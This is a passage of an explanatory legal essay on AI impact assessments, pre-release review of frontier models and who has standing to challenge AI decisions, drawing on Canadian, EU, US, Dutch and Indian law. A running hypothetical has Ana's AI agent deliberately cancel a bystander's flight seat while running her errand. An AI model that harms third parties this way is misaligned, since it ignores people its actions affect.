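| Data, such as whether it is personal and comes from several sources | 18 |
| Effects on rights, dignity, health, income and the environment | 5 |
| Type of decision, degree of automation, reversibility and duration | 5 |
| Consequences of not using the system | 2 |

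The five points for effects are the minimum, because the department answered "little to no impact" to every question about them. It also answered that claimants were not particularly vulnerable and that the stakes were not very high. People who had just lost their jobs might have disagreed, but the department recorded no consultation outside the federal government. Its answers about connections to other computer systems are also hard to reconcile. It reported that the system would have such connections, which added four risk points, but also that it used the information in a closed system without them, which earned a point for precautions.

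According to the assessment, the model was 90% accurate at identifying claims that needed no change. In the worst case, the department closed the file of a claimant who was owed more money. An official would recalculate the benefit if the claimant asked, but Level I doesn't require departments to tell people they are using software, so the claimant might have no reason to ask. The accuracy figure is the sort of impact that worried Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, while the actual harm is the unpaid money. The system may still be worth having, since claimants stuck in a backlog also wait for their money. Outsiders can examine the department's answers only because Canada requires departments to publish them.

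A higher score brings more scrutiny, but no score automatically rules a system out. Canada's immigration department, IRCC (2023), assessed one of its tools at 52 points, which put it at Level II. Levels II to IV require peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The reviewer might be an academic, a specialist contractor or an official from another institution, but need not be anyone the system affects. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. It also requires the department's most senior official to approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, to approve one at Level IV.

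Departments complete the form at the design stage and again shortly before launch, but they only have to publish the second version. The public therefore sees the form when the software is nearly ready, whereas the Aarhus Convention requires participation while all options are open. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists the timing of publication among the directive's challenges.

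There is little evidence of compliance. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question, lists seven published assessments from that department. In 2024 Joanna Redden of Western University and her colleagues counted about 300 automated tools in Canadian government, when the official portal held about twenty assessments. Many of those tools may fall outside the directive, so the difference doesn't prove that departments were breaking the rules. But departments largely decide for themselves whether the directive applies and how to answer the assessment questions, and the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* notes this reliance on self-assessment.

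The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overrule the software. It also proposed deleting the directive's section on the consequences of non-compliance, though the government's general compliance rules would presumably still apply.

Canada's form includes questions about effects on communities, so a careful official could include bystanders. But the directive applies only to a department's decisions about its clients, the people and businesses it serves. It doesn't cover decisions made by private companies or individuals, so Ana wouldn't have to fill in the form before sending her agent to change Ben's flight.

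### Europe's missing six weeks

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a high-risk AI system. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes decisions about benefits, school admissions and asylum. Public bodies, and companies that provide public services, must assess most of these systems. So must banks that use AI to judge whether people can repay loans, and insurers that use it to price life or health cover. The assessment describes how and how often the organisation will use the system, which groups it may affect and how it could harm them. It must also explain who will supervise the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

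In 2023 the European Parliament proposed a much stronger duty. All but the smaller organisations would have had to try to involve representatives of the people likely to be affected, and to give bodies such as consumer agencies and trade unions six weeks to respond. An organisation that couldn't find a way to reduce the risks would have had to abandon the system. Both requirements were dropped during negotiations with the member governments. The final Act says only that organisations "could involve" such representatives, and this wording is in the preamble, which creates no duty.

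Nobody has had to comply with Article 27 yet. The EU has postponed the rules for these high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, people have to rely mainly on the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which requires an assessment when the use of personal data is likely to create a high risk. Organisations must seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate", but they don't have to publish the result.

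Even once Article 27 applies, an organisation will only have to notify the national regulator of its assessment's findings, though the regulator has separate powers to act against dangerous systems. The Act sets maximum fines for breaking many of its rules, but not for breaking Article 27, so any penalty depends on national law. A private employer that doesn't provide a public service can use a high-risk system to screen job applicants without making this assessment.

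Article 27 treats bystanders oddly. The assessment must name the groups likely to be affected, which could include bystanders, but the article exempts software that helps control traffic or supplies of water, gas and electricity, even though a fault in it could hurt a whole neighbourhood. The software's maker has safety duties under other parts of the Act, but Article 27 doesn't require the operator to ask who lives nearby. The duty to assess also falls only on organisations and professionals. The Act doesn't count someone who uses AI for personal purposes as a deployer, so Ana is exempt from this duty too.

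### Colorado retreats and California begins

In 2024, Colorado passed the best-known American state law on assessing AI systems. It would have required many businesses that used AI in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, to assess those systems at least once a year. Legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027 and does not require the assessments.

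Since 1 January 2026, regulations under California's consumer privacy act have required businesses above a certain size to assess new systems before using them in place of human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess systems they were already using. This part of the rule doesn't cover a system that only advises a person who really makes the decision, but Canada would require an assessment for such a system.

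Employees who work on the processing must contribute to the assessment. The business may also consult consumers or organisations that represent them, but it doesn't have to. From April 2028 it must send the state's privacy agency basic information about its assessments and a statement from an executive confirming that they were done. The agency can demand the full report, but the public has no general right to see it. The business itself weighs the privacy risks against the benefits, including the benefits to itself.

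It is too early to say how many businesses comply with California's rule. A New York City law, enforced since 2023, is a discouraging precedent. It requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test them for bias, and to publish a summary. Wright and colleagues examined 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found only 18 published audits. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool influences hiring enough to be covered. California's rule also leaves businesses to judge whether a person or the software really makes the decision.

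California's rule protects people whose personal information a business handles. It gives little protection to bystanders whose information isn't in the data, and it doesn't apply to a private individual who uses an AI agent for an errand, because that person isn't a business.

### A broad treaty and an optional method

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty needed five ratifications to take effect, and it binds only those that ratify it. Governments that join must have measures to identify and reduce AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether some uses call for a pause or a ban. These duties apply to public authorities and companies acting for them, but each government may deal with other companies differently. National security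 activities are exempt.

The treaty requires governments to consider the views of people whose rights may be harmed, but only "where appropriate". HUDERIA, a separate method that the Council of Europe's AI committee adopted in November 2024, explains how to do this. Assessors first study the system's purpose and setting and decide whether it needs a fuller assessment. They then identify the people who might be affected and involve them, making more effort where the risks are greater. They judge each possible harm by how serious and likely it is, how many people are exposed and how reversible it is. EU officials use similar criteria to assess incinerators. The assessors then plan how to avoid, reduce or compensate for the harm, and revisit the whole assessment as the system changes.

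HUDERIA starts with who might be affected rather than with a list of clients or data records, so it could cover someone living beside a road that driverless lorries use. It is also the only one of these schemes with a separate step for engaging affected people. But nobody has to use it, and a government can meet the treaty's requirements with a different method.

### Permission before release

All these rules examine particular uses of AI, and they mostly leave the judgement to whoever wants the system. That doesn't suit a powerful general-purpose model, which can endanger people through uses its developer never chose. In 2026 the US government began to review such models before their release, though no statute required it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, until the Trump administration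 cleared a broad launch in July. The White House's framework for these reviews was officially voluntary. In August, five Democratic senators complained that its standards were opaque and the oversight unpredictable (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

By early December, members of Congress had made three serious proposals to require such reviews by law, but none had passed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026),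 its July version would have required developers to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, with redactions for trade secrets and security.

MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent organisations to test the models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test a model before the company used it, even internally. Testing before internal use matters because that use can also endanger people outside the company. The regulator could also limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require a minimum of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

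*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) outlines the SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors promise civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. The emergency power would start almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider that delay the proposal's biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly.

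Prior approval is closer to consent than anything in the assessment rules, because someone outside the company could refuse it. But American officials would hold that power, not the people at risk, who may live anywhere.

These proposals would also miss most of the decisions that the assessment rules cover. Canada's benefits model is a fairly simple statistical program that no frontier regulator would look at. A benefits office could also misuse an approved model without anyone reviewing the decision to use it. Ana's agent could run on an approved model and still cancel Ben's seat. The SAFE AI Act might help Ben afterwards, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A court would have to decide whether the cancellation counted as unintended, since the agent did it deliberately while carrying out Ana's request.

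## Who can go to court over a decision made by others?

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable to third parties, and environmental law already entitles villagers to a hearing. Such rights are of little use to people who cannot enforce them in court. Before a judge considers whether anyone broke the law, the person suing must have standing, which is the legal right to bring that particular complaint.

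Standing is rarely in doubt when people sue over a loss of their own. The defendant may deny owing them anything, but seldom disputes that they are the right people to sue. Standing is in doubt much more often when someone sues a public body over what it has allowed someone else to do. A villager who objects to an incinerator's permit is in this position, because the permit doesn't require the villager to do anything.

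### Injury, causation and redress

Article III of the US Constitution lets federal courts decide only "Cases" and "Controversies". Judges read those words as requiring three things of anyone who sues, and the standard statement of them comes from the Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992):

- **Injury.** The plaintiff has suffered a concrete and personal harm or will suffer one soon. A hypothetical harm doesn't count.
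- **Causation.** The harm comes from what the defendant did, and not from the independent choice of someone outside the case.
- **Redress.** A win in court would probably prevent the harm or make up for it.

The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to consult wildlife officials before they pay for projects that might wipe out a species. In 1986 the government decided that this requirement didn't apply to projects abroad. Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group, sued and named two members as the injured parties. Joyce Kelly had visited the habitat of the Nile crocodile in Egypt, where American officials were helping to overhaul the Aswan High Dam, and hoped to go back and see a crocodile. Amy Skilbred had visited a part of Sri Lanka that later became the site of an American-funded development project, and hoped to return and see elephants and leopards. A lawyer asked her when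 she would go back, and she said that there was a civil war going on and that it wouldn't be next year.

The court accepted that wanting to watch an animal is an interest the law protects, but held that "some day" intentions don't make an injury imminent. Justice Anthony Kennedy admitted it might seem trivial to make the women buy airline tickets first, but agreed with the result. Four justices also thought a win would achieve little. The agencies paying for the projects weren't parties to the case, and the United States had provided less than 10% of the money for the Sri Lankan project, which might have gone ahead without that funding.

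Congress had tried to make such suits easier by letting "any person" sue over a violation of the act. The court held that Congress can't give that right to people who have no concrete injury. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that enforcing the law on the public's behalf is the president's job, and that a statute letting everyone sue would transfer that job to judges. Kennedy saw a larger role for Congress, which he thought could define new kinds of injury and new chains of causation.

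*What's Standing After Lujan* (1992) points out that the *Lujan* opinion depends on a distinction between people whom the government regulates and people who object to how it treats somebody else. A company required to install a filter can nearly always challenge the order. Neighbours who want a better filter have to show how the company would respond to a stricter rule and that their health would improve as a result.

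### Living next to the dam

The test is easier to meet for people who were denied a procedure meant to protect them. In a footnote in *Lujan*, the Supreme Court gives the example of someone who lives beside the site of a proposed dam. This neighbour can sue if the licensing agency hasn't written an environmental impact statement, even without proof that a statement would change the agency's decision, and even though the dam may take years to build. Under the normal rules on redress and imminence, those problems would end the case.

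The neighbour still needs something concrete to protect, such as a house the dam might flood. A person at the other end of the country who only wants the agency to follow the law has no standing. Winning also brings only a modest benefit, because an agency that loses must write the statement but may then license the same dam.

### Staying away from the river

A plaintiff doesn't need to prove that pollution has damaged the environment. Laidlaw, a company with a hazardous waste incinerator in South Carolina, broke its limit on mercury discharges into the North Tyger River 489 times between 1987 and 1995. The trial judge found no proof that the discharges had harmed the river. But Kenneth Lee Curtis, a member of Friends of the Earth who lived half a mile from the plant, said in an affidavit that the river looked and smelled polluted. He said he would have liked to fish, camp, swim and picnic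 there, but stayed away because of the discharges. The affidavit is quoted in the Federalist Society's *Standing on the Shoulders of Scrap*.

In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the Supreme Court decided 7–2 that this was enough. The test, it wrote, is "not injury to the environment but injury to the plaintiff", and Curtis had reasonably given up something he valued. The fines would go to the Treasury, not to him, but they would discourage the company from further violations. The Congressional Research Service's *The Pendulum Swings Back* called the decision a substantial retreat from the court's environmental standing decisions of the 1990s, all of which had gone against the plaintiffs.

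In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the US Supreme Court accepted a much longer chain of causes. Massachusetts and other plaintiffs challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The state was losing coastal land it owned to the rising sea, which counted as an injury. American transport produced only about 6% of the world's carbon dioxide, and new rules would have reduced that share slowly, but five of the nine justices thought a partial remedy was enough. They also relied on a right to challenge the agency that Congress had written into the Clean Air Act, and gave Massachusetts "special solicitude" because it was a state, so a homeowner on the same coast can't count on the same treatment.

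In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that people who had changed their behaviour for fear of surveillance lacked standing to sue. A 2008 law allowed the government to monitor foreigners' communications abroad without individual warrants. American lawyers, journalists and campaigners expected it to pick up their conversations with clients and sources, so some of them stopped using the phone and flew abroad to talk in person. The court said that a future injury must be "certainly impending", though it acknowledged in a footnote that a "substantial risk" had sometimes been enough. For the plaintiffs to be harmed, the government would have to target their particular contacts, use this law rather than another power, get a special court's approval, succeed in the interception and catch the plaintiffs' own words. Their travel costs didn't give them standing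 either, because people can't create it by spending money to avoid a harm that may never happen.

Like the lawyers, Curtis had avoided something he feared, but in his case everyone knew that Laidlaw was putting mercury in the river. The surveillance the lawyers feared was secret, so they could hardly have proved that anyone was listening, and a rule that requires such proof gives the most protection to secret programmes.

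### Twelve thousand years or four cancers

Small risks spread over many people fit these rules poorly. The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that thins the ozone layer. A treaty banned it from 2005 except for critical uses, and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that the EPA had allowed too many of these uses. The group's expert predicted that the exemptions would cause more than 10 deaths, 2,000 non-fatal skin cancers and 700 cataracts over about 145 years.

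The judges ruled on standing twice and gave opposite answers. In March the D.C. Circuit started from the deaths:

10 deaths ÷ (293 million Americans × 145 years) ≈ 1 in 4.2 billion per person per year

An expert for the pesticide industry said that the NRDC's 490,274 members could expect one death among them from the risk at issue about every 12,000 years. (The court's own annual figure gives about 8,700 years, but that would probably not have helped the NRDC.) The judges called the risk minuscule and refused standing. In a footnote, they put an individual's chance of a non-fatal skin cancer at 1 in 21 million over the next 145 years. But 2,000 cancers among 293 million people over 145 years come to 1 in 21 million *per year*, so the footnote understated this risk by a factor of 145.

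In August the same three judges withdrew that opinion. The EPA's expert had told them that it made more sense to express the risk over a lifetime. By the industry's estimate, the lifetime risk of a non-fatal skin cancer was 1 in 200,000, and by the EPA's it was 1 in 129,000. Multiplied across the membership, this gives:

490,274 ÷ 200,000 ≈ 2.5 cancers

490,274 ÷ 129,000 ≈ 3.8 cancers

The D.C. Circuit inferred that two to four members would develop cancer because of the rule, and granted standing. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one case among the members is between 91% and 98%.

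The pesticide was the same as in March, but the judges now counted cancers, which were about 200 times as common as deaths, and counted them over a lifetime instead of a year. The number of members expected to get cancer also depends on the size of the group. A club of 1,000 people would expect fewer than 0.01 cancers, though each person would face the same risk as a member of the NRDC. Endörfer's villages had the same problem, since each could approve flights that the whole nation could not. The court avoided saying whether a numerical approach was right. The NRDC still lost because the limits it wanted to enforce came from later meetings of the treaty's member countries, whose decisions there aren't American law.

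The court soon became more cautious. Public Citizen, a consumer group with 130,000 members, complained that a weak standard for tyre-pressure warnings would lead to more car accidents. The D.C. Circuit (2007) asked for more evidence, requiring the group to show both that the standard substantially increased the risk and that the resulting danger was substantial. The D.C. Circuit (2008) found that the group had not shown this and dismissed its challenge.

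The Supreme Court decided *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* a year later. The Forest Service had decided that it could sell burnt timber from small areas without inviting comments or hearing appeals, and environmental groups challenged this exemption. One of their members used a site in California where the service planned such a sale, but the two sides had settled that dispute. Another member had visited dozens of national forests and expected to visit more, but he couldn't name a planned sale that would spoil a place he meant to go. Five justices held that this wasn't enough to let the groups sue, and that losing the chance to comment isn't an injury unless it threatens some concrete interest.

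Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, pointed out that the groups had hundreds of thousands of members and the service was planning thousands of sales, so some member was very likely to come across one. Scalia replied that this was "a hitherto unheard-of test for organizational standing", as quoted on Jotwell, a site where law professors review each other's work.

*Summers* doesn't clearly overrule the methyl bromide decision, because thinner ozone raises every member's risk, while a timber sale harms only the people who use that forest. But a group now has a weak case if it can say only that someone among its members will probably be hurt. That is a problem for people challenging an AI system that makes occasional, unpredictable mistakes. Claims for money are harder still, because the court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a risk of future harm may justify an injunction but doesn't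 by itself entitle anyone to damages.

### Suing over someone else's rights

In law, "third-party standing" means standing to bring a claim that rests on another person's legal rights, which is much narrower than the standing of third parties in general. Ben's mother is a third party to Ana's errand. She would need third-party standing to sue over Ben's seat, but not to sue for the wages she lost by meeting his plane, because that claim, however weak, would be her own.

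Courts usually refuse to hear claims based on another person's rights. The person who holds the right may not want to sue, or may want a different result, and is normally the best person to argue the case. In *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that anyone who relies on another person's rights must personally have suffered an injury. The plaintiff also needs a close relationship with the right-holder, and something must hinder the right-holder from suing.

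*Singleton v. Wulff* (1976) shows how a plaintiff can meet these conditions. Two doctors challenged a Missouri law that stopped the state's health programme for the poor from paying for abortions that weren't medically necessary. The doctors had their own injury because the state wasn't paying them. Four justices also allowed them to rely on their patients' rights, reasoning that a woman can't safely have an abortion without a doctor. She may also avoid suing because she wants privacy or because the pregnancy will be over long before the lawsuit is.

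The relationship can be much more distant. In *Powers v. Ohio* (1991), a white defendant objected that the prosecutor had removed Black people from his jury because of their race. The court let him assert the jurors' right to equal treatment, although he had probably never spoken to them. Both he and the jurors had an interest in keeping discrimination out of the courtroom, and he had a strong reason to argue the point well because winning it might overturn his conviction. A rejected juror, by contrast, has little reason to pay for a lawsuit over a few days of jury service.

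In *Kowalski v. Tesmer* (2004), the Supreme Court refused to let two lawyers sue on behalf of future clients. Michigan had stopped providing free lawyers for most appeals by poor defendants who had pleaded guilty, and the two lawyers took such appeals. The Court held that lawyers have no close relationship with clients they don't yet have, and that the defendants could raise the issue themselves. The dissenters doubted that poor people could do this without lawyers. The next year a poor defendant, Antonio Halbert, brought the question to the Supreme Court and won.

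An association that sues for its members is also relying on other people's rights, but it doesn't need an injury of its own. The rules differ as follows:

| Who sues | Whose rights | Who must have an injury | What else the court requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with third-party standing | Another person's | The person suing | A close relationship, and an obstacle to the other person's own suit |
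| An association, for its members | The members' | At least one member | A link to the association's purpose, and no need for individual members to take part |
| An organisation, for itself | Its own | The organisation | Causation and redress, as for any plaintiff |

The NRDC and Friends of the Earth both sued on behalf of their members. *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* shows how hard it is for a campaigning organisation to sue on its own behalf. In 2016 and 2021 the Food and Drug Administration made it easier to get mifepristone, an abortion drug. Several doctors and medical associations that opposed abortion sued, though they neither prescribed nor used the drug. The doctors said more women would arrive at hospital with complications, and doctors might then have to complete an abortion against their conscience or neglect other patients.

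The justices unanimously held that the doctors lacked standing. Federal law already lets doctors refuse to take part in abortions, and the link between a looser rule and a doctor's heavier workload was too indirect. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that otherwise an emergency doctor could sue over a higher speed limit because it would bring in more crash victims. The associations argued that they had standing because they had spent time and money on studies, petitions and public education to oppose the agency. The Court replied that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing", since any group could then challenge almost any policy by spending a dollar to oppose it.

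The associations had relied on *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), in which a landlord falsely told a housing charity's Black employee that no flats were available. The charity could sue because it ran a counselling service for home-seekers, and the false information interfered directly with that work. A group that provides a service may therefore have standing where one that only campaigns doesn't.

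Justice Clarence Thomas went further, writing that letting an association sue for its members is a form of third-party standing, and that both may be unconstitutional. He noted that a retirees' organisation with nearly 38 million members could now go to court over an injury to one of them. No other justice joined him. If a majority adopted his view, environmental groups would have to find individuals willing to sue in their own names.

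### Clementines and heatwaves

European law relies on associations more openly. The Aarhus Convention promises people a hearing on environmental decisions and a way to challenge them in court. Where its rules on hearings apply, people can challenge both the procedure and the substance of a decision if they have a sufficient interest or, in some countries, if they claim that it infringes one of their rights. Recognised environmental organisations qualify automatically. Countries have more freedom to limit who can sue over other breaches of environmental law. In both cases, the procedure must be fair, timely and "not prohibitively expensive".

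The European Court of Justice enforced the rule on organisations against Germany in 2011. German courts would hear an environmental group only if the decision infringed an individual's rights, so nobody could sue on behalf of a protected habitat. The court held that a group fighting a coal-fired power station at Lünen could rely on EU nature law even though that law gave individuals no rights.

The same court has made EU institutions much harder to sue. In 1963 it heard a complaint from Plaumann, a German importer of clementines, after the European Commission refused to let Germany lower the import duty on them. A person can challenge a decision addressed to someone else only if it is of "individual concern" to them, which the judges took to mean that it must affect them because of something that sets them apart from everyone else. The court ruled against Plaumann because anyone can import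 clementines.

Under that test, the more people a measure harms, the less likely it is that any of them can sue. In 2021 the court applied it to families from Europe, Kenya and Fiji who argued that the EU's climate targets were too weak. Drought and flooding were damaging their farms and homes, but the court held that none of them had standing because climate change affects everyone in some way. They could still have sued national authorities in national courts, which can refer questions about EU law to the European Court of Justice.

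The committee that monitors the Aarhus Convention had found that the EU was breaking the treaty by shutting out the public in this way. The EU responded in 2021 with a procedure that avoids Plaumann's test. Environmental organisations can ask an EU institution to reconsider many of its decisions and go to court if it refuses. Since 2023, members of the public can do the same if they show that the decision infringes their rights or if at least 4,000 people from five countries support the request.

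The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, faced a similar problem in *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024). Heatwaves are especially dangerous for older women. An association of more than 2,000 of them, and four individual women over 80, complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The court rejected the four women's complaints because they had not shown the intense exposure to the effects of climate change and the pressing need for protection that it requires of individuals. But it accepted the association's complaint and found, by 16 votes to one, that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life.

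An association has to be lawfully established, work on the issue under its own rules and be qualified to represent people threatened by climate change. Unlike an American association, it doesn't have to show that at least one of its members could have sued alone. Under the American rule, the Swiss women might have had no such member on the same facts.

### Letting almost anyone sue

India's courts have gone further. In *S.P. Gupta v. Union of India* (1981), the Supreme Court held that any member of the public acting in good faith may sue on behalf of people whose poverty or disadvantage keeps them out of court. Judges have even treated letters as petitions. M.C. Mehta, a lawyer who owned no land on the Ganges, sued over its pollution, and in 1987 the court told tanneries near Kanpur to treat their waste or close. It later explained that he could sue because he wanted to protect the people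 who used the water.

These powers can also hurt people who aren't in court. In another of Mehta's cases, the judges ordered 168 factories to leave Delhi in 1996, putting thousands of jobs at risk. The legal scholar Anuj Bhuwania argues in *Courting the People* (2017) that in such cases the judges reshaped the city without properly hearing the workers and slum dwellers who were harmed. In 2010 the Supreme Court told judges to check petitioners' credentials and to penalise frivolous suits.

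American judges share this concern about speaking for others. *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* defends narrow standing partly because it lets the people most directly affected decide whether and how to sue, and because courts make better decisions when they can see what a rule did to somebody. Its main argument, though, is that elected officials answer to voters for how they enforce the law, and that judges would end up supervising everything the government does if all 330 million Americans could sue whenever they thought it was acting illegally. The opinion accepts that nobody may be able to challenge some unlawful decisions in court, and tells people to take those complaints to Congress, the president or the voters.

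Percival (2001), in *Escaping the Common Law's Shadow*, argues for wider standing, at least when citizens sue to enforce a statute. On this view, judges who require the kind of personal injury that would support an ordinary private lawsuit are applying an old model to modern regulation. Percival cites legal scholar Cass Sunstein's point that Congress often regulates precisely to prevent harms that are systemic or a matter of probability, which courts using the old model can't redress.

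The case for wide standing is strongest where one side can sue more easily than the other. A factory owner can challenge a limit that is too strict, but the neighbours struggle to challenge one that is too lax, so an agency that wants to stay out of court has a reason to be lax. Telling the neighbours to rely on the democratic process is also a poor answer when the elected legislature has invited citizens to sue. Scalia replied that Congress can't give away the president's duty to enforce the law. But a judge who orders an agency to obey a statute is hardly taking over the president's job, and the justices readily issue such orders when a factory owner sues.

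None of this requires India's approach. Courts can vet associations, as the European judges did with the Swiss women. This addresses much of the worry about too many lawsuits and lets a court ask whom the plaintiffs represent, but it does little for people who have no association to represent them.

### A data centre near Evanston

State courts don't have to follow Article III, but many apply equally demanding rules of their own. In the summer of 2026, commissioners in Uinta County, Wyoming, gave Prometheus Hyperscale a permit for a data centre near Evanston. Three residents, one of whom later withdrew, asked a court to review it. According to WyoFile (2026), they were worried about property values and safety, and accused the county of holding private meetings and failing to do an environmental study, particularly of the centre's water system.

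Judge James Kaste dismissed the case on 17 August after the two remaining challengers missed the deadline for answering the county's request to dismiss it. He also found that they lacked standing, because they had described no harm "different from any other person in Uinta County". *Prometheus Pushes Ahead On $32B Wyoming Data Centers As Legal Challenge Fades* (Jean, 2026) reports that the permits remain in place and that the company's president called the case frivolous.

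Under this ruling, a family with a well beside the site might still have qualified by describing the danger to it, and Kaste noted that these petitioners had passed up the chance to explain themselves. But his wording is closer to Plaumann's test than to the federal one. Under *Lujan*, many people can suffer the same concrete injury. If the data centre raised every water bill in the county by $20 a month, each resident would have an injury that a federal court could recognise, but no resident's injury would differ from their neighbours'.

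Residents can also sue too soon. In June a federal judge dismissed a suit against a planned power plant and data centre in West Virginia because residents had sued before the permits were approved, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal Agencies Escape Lawsuit Over West Virginia Power Plant* (2026). In Wyoming, an association could have continued without Christy Katzl, one of the two remaining petitioners, who told Jean that she stood by her concerns but had to step back because she was about to have cancer surgery.

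## Who can challenge an AI delegation today, and who should be able to?

Decision subjects, such as people whose benefits a computer has cut, have the clearest rights. They have lost something definite and usually have a letter from whoever made the decision. People harmed by a decision about somebody else have fewer options, and people who only face a risk have hardly any.

### Rights to an explanation

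In Europe, a claimant can start with Article 22 of the GDPR, which bars an organisation from leaving a decision with legal or similarly serious effects entirely to software unless a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person affected has explicitly agreed. If the organisation relies on a contract or that person's agreement, the person can insist that a human review the decision.

An organisation might try to avoid this by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The European Court of Justice made that harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In a 2025 case, a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how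 the check had used their data. A company that says its method is a trade secret must let a regulator or judge assess that claim.

The EU's AI Act adds two rights. The first, in Article 85, has since 2 August 2026 let anyone who thinks somebody has broken the Act complain to a national regulator, even if they haven't been harmed themselves. But the regulator only has to take the complaint into account, whereas someone who complains under the GDPR can go to court if the regulator ignores them for three months. The rules for most high-risk systems also don't begin until December 2027, so there is less to complain about before then.

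Article 86 lets people ask an organisation what part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affected them, even if an official made the final choice. The article began to apply in August 2026, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in the part of the Act that the EU postponed. An agency could therefore argue that it needn't answer such requests until December 2027.

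Americans have no general equivalent, so claimants have turned to the constitutional right to due process, which entitles people to a fair procedure before the state takes a benefit away. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) follows one such case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, over fourteen years. Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for disabled people on Medicaid, the public health programme for the poor, and said the formula was a trade secret. The claimants couldn't examine it, so they argued that they never had a meaningful chance to contest the cuts. In 2017 they won a court-mandated replacement, which Idaho still hadn't fully introduced by 2026.

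Ben is a decision subject too, but the only organisation he can easily question is the airline. If the GDPR applies, he can ask the airline for its records about him, which might show how he lost his seat. He can't make the same request of Ana, because the GDPR exempts what individuals do for purely personal purposes.

### The secret risk model in the Netherlands

People can't use any of these rights if they don't know that software has singled them out. The Dutch government used its System Risk Indication, or SyRI, to look for benefit and tax fraud, but only in what it called problem districts. From 2014, agencies could combine up to 17 categories of data about residents, including their jobs, fines, taxes, property, debts and benefits. The program compared the data with a secret risk model and flagged people as worth investigating. Their details could stay on a register for up to two years,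 and officials didn't automatically tell them.

In 2018 five organisations, including the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, the campaign group Privacy First and a national council that represents benefits claimants, sued the state. Two well-known writers, Tommy Wieringa and Maxim Februari, sued alongside them, and the trade union federation FNV joined later. The organisations didn't have to prove that SyRI had flagged any particular person, because the Dutch Civil Code lets an association or foundation sue to protect other people's similar interests if its own statutes commit it to those interests. The American lawyers in *Clapper* lost because they couldn't show that anyone was listening to their calls. A Dutch claimant suing alone might have had similar trouble proving that SyRI had flagged them.

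The District Court of The Hague ruled for the organisations in February 2020. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. Because the state had disclosed neither the risk model nor the indicators it used, the court couldn't check how SyRI worked, and residents couldn't defend themselves against a flag. The judges also saw a danger that a program used only in poor districts would link suspicion to low income or a migrant background. They declared the law non-binding, without deciding whether a flag was an automated decision under the GDPR.

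The state stopped using SyRI and didn't appeal. Parliament has since passed a broader law on data-sharing between agencies, which opponents call Super SyRI. Since 2020, Dutch law has set stricter requirements for organisations that sue on behalf of others, including evidence that they represent the people concerned, though it is more lenient with public-interest suits that don't seek damages. Elsewhere in the EU, a similar group might not be allowed to sue, because the GDPR lets each country decide whether organisations may do so without instructions from an affected person.

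### Harm through another person's chatbot

Bystanders can mostly challenge an AI delegation only after it has harmed them. In April 2026, families affected by a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven suits against OpenAI. Their law firm, Edelson (2026), says that in June 2025, months before the attack, the company's monitoring system flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account for planning gun violence. The complaints allege that a safety team judged the threat credible and urged OpenAI's leaders to tell the police, but that the leaders overruled the team and closed the account, and the shooter opened another. No court has tested these allegations yet, but OpenAI has acknowledged that it didn't alert the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised.

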